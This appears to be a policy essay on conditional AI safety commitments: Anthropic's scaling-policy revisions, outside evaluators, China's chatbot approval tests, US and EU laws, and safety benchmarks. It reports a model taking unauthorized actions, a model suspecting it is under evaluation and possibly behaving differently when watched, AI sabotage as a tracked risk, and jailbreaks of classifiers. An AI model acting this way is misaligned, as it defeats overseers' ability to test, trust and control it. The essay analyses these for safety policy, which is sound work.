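Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies are slow, as drug trials are, but a drug stays the same during its trial, while more powerful AI models were already on sale by the time these studies ended.

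Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of early December 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
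| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same, even for well-funded teams |
| Sabotaging an organization that relies on it heavily | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor it | The AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
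| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and publish findings subject to outside review | The same as for new weapons, even for teams backed by powerful states and for the company's own insiders |

Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the last column "unilaterally". It does promise to delay development in two situations involving a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and its own are weaker. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to, which is also when its executives would feel the most pressure to continue.

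The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that reaches one.

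Both companies also left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore brought its policy closer to those of its main rivals.

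### What an insider says the policy achieved

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the policy did inside a company. Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the policy, and led the 2026 rewrite. He is an employee explaining a change he had pushed for, but he credits the old policy with a success and takes some of the blame for its failures.

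The success concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became more resistant to jailbreaks for weapons-related uses than they would have without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal, and an officer responsible for meeting it, made it harder for any one team to neglect the work. Karnofsky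 is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic says some other companies now have similar classifiers for biological weapons. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, as it hoped, or had their own reasons. If they had their own reasons, Anthropic might eventually have built classifiers even without the policy.

It is also unclear how much the classifiers reduce harm. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's account thinks people can still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, far less than it takes to build a biological weapon. The critic admits to having thought about the question for only about five hours. Even if the estimate is right, needing ten hours may deter casual users but not a determined group.

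The classifiers also protect only the conversations they run on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for these chats over 11 months, and that Anthropic downgraded an earlier verdict on its own safeguards as a result. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users. But a test of how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks would not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers weren't running on these chats. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report, a type of document that the 2026 rewrite introduced.

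Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, but much of the effort went into a few measures that protect model weights. The main one was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so the limit makes them slow to steal. For example, if a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the system let out only 2 gigabytes an hour (both figures are invented), a thief would need about six weeks to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

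Karnofsky thinks this limit was a reasonable bet. But he worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentive pay predicts this problem. Karnofsky doesn't say how many small improvements Anthropic would otherwise have made.

### Why the next level did not create the same urgency

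Under the old policy, more capable models would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic had left these largely undefined, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

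The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 therefore disappeared. Staff could try unlikely approaches that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a target creates useful pressure when it is ambitious but achievable.

The spending model makes the same prediction, and some people had judged this test too hard in advance. In 2024 RAND, a research organization, described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The critic of Karnofsky's account also recalls telling Anthropic employees that the goal was unreachable. But this is one company, and the only evidence that urgency fell is Karnofsky's account.

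The new roadmap offers a small test of Karnofsky's view that a realistic goal gets results even without the threat of a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on October 6 with an automated system. This fits Karnofsky's view, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded its own work, and finishing almost three months early could also mean that the goal was too easy.

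### "An enormous amount of pressure"

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that its models were dangerous. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished it weren't under that pressure.

Anthropic had a lot of room for judgment in applying its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside review, concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very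 low, though the claim could still be true.

The current threshold is reached when AI capabilities improve at double the previous pace, making two years' progress in one, and automated research is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold.

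METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) interpreted METR's wider study of Anthropic as showing that the company had crossed the threshold by the autumn.

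The measurements are too imprecise to settle this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to between 17-fold and 729-fold growth in a year. With a range this wide, the decision-maker can honestly choose either answer, so the consequences of each answer matter a great deal.

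On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier drafts. On October 26, the company had warned investors that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened in the past. On November 9, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. It based the next day's declaration on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

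The old policy had a similar threshold for AI that dramatically accelerated AI development, and Karnofsky says that declaring the threshold crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Less than nine months after removing that requirement, the company made a comparable declaration. This supports his argument that companies assess risk more honestly when the answer has milder consequences for them. But the acceleration may have become harder to deny, and a company selling shares has another reason to be candid, since investors can sue if it hides a serious risk. An honest assessment is also less useful if the company has to do little in response.

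### Nine versions in three years

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with arguments about risk; allows six months between full tests instead of three; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds and splits thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
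| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied promise to pause; adds risk reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; requires the company to disclose when it redacts a risk report |

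Some revisions tightened parts of the policy. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 added thresholds, and version 3.2 gave the trust more power over the company's reviewers. Anthropic also loosened some rules for practical reasons. It found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

The timing of version 2.2 is more suspicious, because Anthropic published it in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Until then, the security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that its weights were safe from its own most skilled employees. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

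That argument is reasonable, because someone who wants help with a weapon would usually find it easier to trick the model than to steal it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier. Karnofsky says some people at the company had believed they were aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. So the revision removed a requirement that the company would have struggled to meet, just as that requirement came into force.

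Version 3.0 changed more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking the promise was firmer than it was.

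The later changes to thresholds are harder to judge. Version 3.1 clarified that the AI research threshold referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, so the threshold was harder to reach than some readers had thought.

Under the new wording in version 3.4, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if AI tools double the pace of research but a decline in other sources of progress halves it again, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives less reason to expect this. The explanation is sensible, but the change also left fewer situations in which Anthropic would have to declare that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic made that declaration anyway four months later, so the change can't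 have helped it avoid doing so for long.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the intent of the policy.

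Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his account, calls if-then commitments "dead". A critical commenter on Karnofsky's account, apparently also Habryka, reports being told by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter says these employees dismissed people who predicted that Anthropic would change the rules when they became inconvenient, and therefore regards version 3.0 as a broken promise, whatever the policy's text allowed.

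Karnofsky and the critic both think the highest security requirements were out of reach, and the critic faults Anthropic for ever claiming otherwise. They disagree about what made the commitment valuable. A promise to stop is valuable to an outsider deciding whether to trust Anthropic, or to work there, because it holds when stopping is expensive. Karnofsky was never aiming for a company to stop on its own. He thinks most of the policy's effect came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that the leadership had publicly announced a goal, so that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance.

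Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would do any good. He expects that, in the current political climate, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. The critic could reply that a company can justify keeping its lead indefinitely by saying it will soon use that lead for safety.

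In Kleit's model, firms keep investing when they are unsure of getting relief, which suggests that both sides are partly right. Even a doubtful promise to pause may have pushed Anthropic to build safeguards, but the company removed the doubt by announcing in advance that it would not necessarily pause. This made little difference to safeguards it could never have built in time, but it may have weakened the incentive to build those that were merely expensive.

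Events later in 2026 are some evidence against the claim that companies have abandoned conditional commitments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorized actions. OpenAI had already disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. This conditional permission within the company gave people who wanted to build new features a reason to finish the security work.

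On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in releasing the company's latest model because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard required for more capable models. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also reports that Amodei prefers blocking new models until safeguards are ready over limiting computing power for research, because blocking models creates an incentive to build safer technology.

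Anthropic held back models after it had stopped promising to, which weakens the idea that only a binding promise can make a company wait. But the pause in training followed embarrassing incidents, not a threshold in the policy, and Anthropic decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough. Both delays were far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the higher security levels might take.

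### Outsiders in the building

Until recently, outside reviewers depended heavily on what companies chose to show them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but did not remove anything from it.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. CyberScoop names SecureBio and Accenture as other embedded evaluators. OpenAI followed in November by embedding evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These groups publish independently,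 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily tell the public more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it said this could help other AI developers move faster. As evaluators get closer to the decisive evidence, more of it is likely to be a trade secret. Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from the release of a model, though it does depend on the companies for access.

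### A model that suspects a test

Embedded evaluators can check whether a company ran its tests fairly, but the model may detect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to do so.

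Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves 3 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of trials, testers will see it misbehave in about 12 of every 10,000 trials. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 300 of every 10,000 cases, 25 times as often.

The institute's finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 has such a gap, because a model's reasoning can raise the possibility that it is in a test without changing its behavior. The finding also concerns tests of behavior, not the tests of ability that determine whether a model has reached a threshold. But it makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of safety. That matters more under Anthropic's current policy than under the early versions, because the company's case for safety now relies partly on evidence that its models are unlikely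 to deceive or sabotage.

Tests can also cause harm directly. Axios reports that the models in Anthropic's summer incidents were running without their normal protections against hacking, because testers wanted to see what the models could do. In one case, someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment. Finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability may require letting it use that ability, and safety then depends on how well the test environment contains the model.

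### Did the commitments speed up AI?

There is no direct evidence that if-then commitments made AI more capable sooner. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but it thinks that AI systems doing research probably account for most of the increase. Anthropic also can't be compared with a similar leading company that had no such framework, because its main rivals adopted their own at about the same time.

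One plausible way the commitments could have sped up AI development is through recruitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Amodei hopes that this pushes rivals to copy the practice, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The policy added to the total effort if it attracted talented researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry, but if they would have gone to OpenAI instead, it mostly changed where they worked.

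The policy may also have replaced a stricter expectation. The critic who commented on Karnofsky's account had believed that Anthropic promised not to advance the state of AI capabilities at all. When the critic complained that it had done so, employees disputed this and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's real commitment. A conditional commitment replaced something closer to a ban, at least in that argument. But Anthropic needed competitive models to stay in business, so it would probably have built them even without the policy.

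The effect on capabilities also depends on which safeguards a company has to build. The weapons classifiers are an add-on that few customers would pay for, and they sometimes block harmless requests. But businesses want AI agents that stay within their instructions, so money spent on preventing unauthorized actions also improves the product, and customers may then give the agents more to do.

The delays slowed development, but their effect was small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. A company that stopped all research for six weeks a year but otherwise advanced at twice its old pace would still make about 77 percent more progress a year than before. Anthropic's pauses stopped only some of its training and delayed some releases, while much of its other research could continue.

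## AI laws that tie release to tests

Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to release a model. In China, companies must satisfy a government agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering a chatbot to the public. Since August 2023, any generative AI service that could influence public opinion has needed a safety assessment and a CAC filing before launch.

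Scholars disagreed at first about whether the filing was a formality. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. The lawyers described it as close to a license. The company gives officials test accounts, and the officials question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and tries again. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time repeating these steps.

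### What the chatbot has to get right

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, gender discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. Its recommended assessment uses three banks of questions, which the company has to update at least monthly.

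| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on the second bank but fail the third. The third bank must also include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't simply block those subjects.

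A model that answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions still passes. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a user who rephrased a forbidden question 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. The standard separately requires services to suspend users who keep asking such questions. Bit Wise found in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft did not require companies to try to jailbreak their own models.

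Companies write their own questions and usually run the tests themselves. Writing easy questions helps them less because officials run a second, unpublished test. The standard is legally only a recommendation, and meeting it does not guarantee approval. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of 95, because provincial officials often demand more than the standard requires.

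### Coaching for the exam

There is good evidence that companies train their models to pass. The standard suggests optimizing a model with a bank of risky test questions and then testing it again. If that bank overlaps with the one used in the assessment, the model is tested on questions it was already optimized for. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times article in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company said the company failed its first review for unclear reasons and asked other companies what to change. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, after months.

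Companies can also hire agencies to help with the filing. The reporter for ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* posed as a student startup and got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) from sellers on Taobao, a shopping site. One seller offered to write the documents in 15 working days while the startup optimized the model, and to give a full refund if the CAC rejected the filing. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, compares such agencies to test-preparation services.

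Passing gives companies benefits beyond access to customers. Many local governments require a successful filing before a company can apply for research subsidies or cheap computing power, though they don't guarantee either. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). If app stores check filings too, unapproved products become harder to sell.

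The rules have created a market for compliance. BotSmart, a company that sells these services, valued China's AI safety market at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024, a figure that ChinaTalk considers inflated. Some larger firms in this market also study how models work and whether people could lose control of them. But ChinaTalk reports that regulators have focused on political and social content and rarely raise chemical or biological weapons, so companies have little commercial reason to buy such research. By July 2026, authorities had begun building a new benchmark for large models that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

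### Did the models change?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology doesn't explain the gap.

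ChatGLM, the one Chinese model whose tested version predated the 2023 rules, refused only 10 percent. This is consistent with the rules having changed the models, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study can't establish the cause. According to a US government memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship. The US government has its own reasons to look for such signs, but the finding matches what the companies say they are doing.

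Much of the work of making Chinese chatbots comply seems to go into add-ons outside the model. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. It also reports that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people toward self-harm, but can be easier to jailbreak in English. Whether harm fell depends on what counts as harm. The Chinese government wants chatbots to withhold facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but many people would consider withholding those facts harmful.

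Chinese models have scored well in international rankings despite the test requirement. Bit Wise suggested that the requirement might push some companies toward products for business customers, which face lighter review, or toward launching abroad while they wait. Nobody has measured how much investment shifted in either direction.

### Publishing a report instead of passing a test

American states and the European Union mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk.

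| Rule | What the developer must do | Can a bad result block release? |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | File documents and satisfy the regulator's tests before launch | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Judge the risk acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, but the developer sets the criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report before release or at the same time | Only through the developer's own framework |
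| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a report before release | The law sets no criterion |

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that releases one has to publish the release date, the intended uses, the supported languages, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. This part of the law allows a developer to release a model even if the results are alarming.

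SB 53 also requires large developers to write a safety framework and comply with it, so a company whose framework promises to hold back dangerous models would break the law by releasing one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of 12 published company policies contained conditions for halting deployment. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Precise promises are also easier for prosecutors to enforce, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

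The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but negotiations with the governor removed this condition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the act's final amendment to March 27, 2026. Large developers will have to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding to release a model, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, but the law doesn't define which safeguards are good enough.

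The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a conditional permission. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they normally have to give the AI Office a report on it by the time it goes on sale. The office doesn't approve models in advance, although the AI Act allows the European Commission to order a dangerous one off the market.

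Legislators who wanted a stricter test would face a technical problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A law that allowed release whenever testers found nothing dangerous would therefore reward developers for hiring weak testers.

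### Driving tests for cars without drivers

Regulators have more experience with self-driving cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, sets conditions for cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways while the driver looks away. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority, which audits the design and has the car tested on a track and on public roads.

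Under one criterion, when another vehicle cuts in front, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The 0.35 seconds is time to react, and the 6 is the assumed braking rate in meters per second squared. If the automated car is 10 meters per second faster, it must avoid any crash that is more than about 1.2 seconds away. Engineers can design for a requirement like this and check their progress in simulation.

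The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometers per hour, and Mercedes-Benz built one for motorway traffic jams, which Germany approved in December 2021. After an amendment raised the limit to 130, Mercedes won approval for a version that works at up to 95. The rule therefore appears to have shaped the product. Robotaxis developed faster in the United States, where federal law requires no approval before a car goes on sale and states decide who may operate cars without a driver. American companies also had more money and a long head start, so the difference in rules doesn't fully explain the faster development.

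California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. Companies testing there have had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software fails or the safety driver has to take over. The state never set a maximum disengagement rate, but journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which made that figure an unofficial criterion.

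The disengagement rate was a poor measure. A company can improve its score by driving on easy roads or by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Companies also counted disengagements differently. Apple reported about one per mile for 2018, but about one per 2,000 miles once it began counting only important ones. For 2019, Baidu ranked above Waymo, although it had driven only 108,300 miles in California and Waymo had driven 1.45 million.

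Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement for 2022. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

There is little sign that the disengagement figures influenced engineering. Companies mostly disputed the measure, and several did much of their testing in states that did not collect it. The permits mattered far more, since losing them helped end Cruise's business. In April 2025, California's regulator proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing before a car company could move to the next permit. Companies can easily work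 toward a minimum distance, but the requirement also encourages them to test in easy conditions.

### Banning superintelligence until it is safe

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed.

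This has the form of a conditional permission, but it gives a developer little to work toward. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would count them. A company could pay for research on controlling AI to try to persuade scientists, but its rivals would benefit just as much from the result, as with the clean mine that Wisconsin required. It would also have to make its case without building the system, whereas a drug company can give its drug to volunteers. A company might find it cheaper to win over the public.

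A requirement as vague as scientific consensus has an advantage for people who fear superintelligence, because nobody can train a model to score well on it or pass it through a loophole in the wording. The signatories wanted to stop a race, so a criterion that attracted investment might have defeated their purpose.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer to a categorical ban. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

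A list of forbidden traits gives developers a different target, which is to build the most useful systems they can without those traits. Israel's single-warhead shell was a similar response to the cluster munition treaty. Avoiding the traits will slow development if they are central to what makes AI powerful. Otherwise, companies will spend their money designing around the definition. Under the pause, a developer that expected it to end would instead invest in whatever evidence officials seemed likely to accept.

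### When a safer model is also a better one

A safety criterion meant to restrain AI might speed up its development, because the same work often makes AI both safer and more useful. A carmaker, by contrast, could add a catalytic converter without making the car faster.

The best-known example began as safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, asked which was better, and trained the robot using a model of those choices. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original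 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which set off a surge of investment in AI.

Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI only modestly, because simpler kinds of training would have worked nearly as well and companies would soon have found them. He may be right about the method, but it is harder to know when a product as popular as ChatGPT would otherwise have appeared.

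In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on AI safety tests track general capability. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between each safety test's ranking of the models and the ranking by capabilities score, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

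The correlation between a model's capability and its score was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. A developer could score well on either by building a more capable model, without doing any safety work. The correlations were much weaker for tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of nearly −0.9.

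Two common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified differ only slightly, but their correlations with capability were about 0.95 and 0.2. The second measures only the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The first also gives a better score to models that know more answers, so a law that used it would mostly reward capability.

These correlations compare existing models, so they don't show what would happen if a law made passing one of the tests a condition of release and companies began to game it. A high correlation also doesn't make a test worthless, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the reason for the improvement.

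Later evidence is mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge by establishing a model's beliefs and then pressuring it to contradict them. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest, so meeting a criterion based on this test would require separate work on honesty. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu, Ilhan and colleagues, 2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning.

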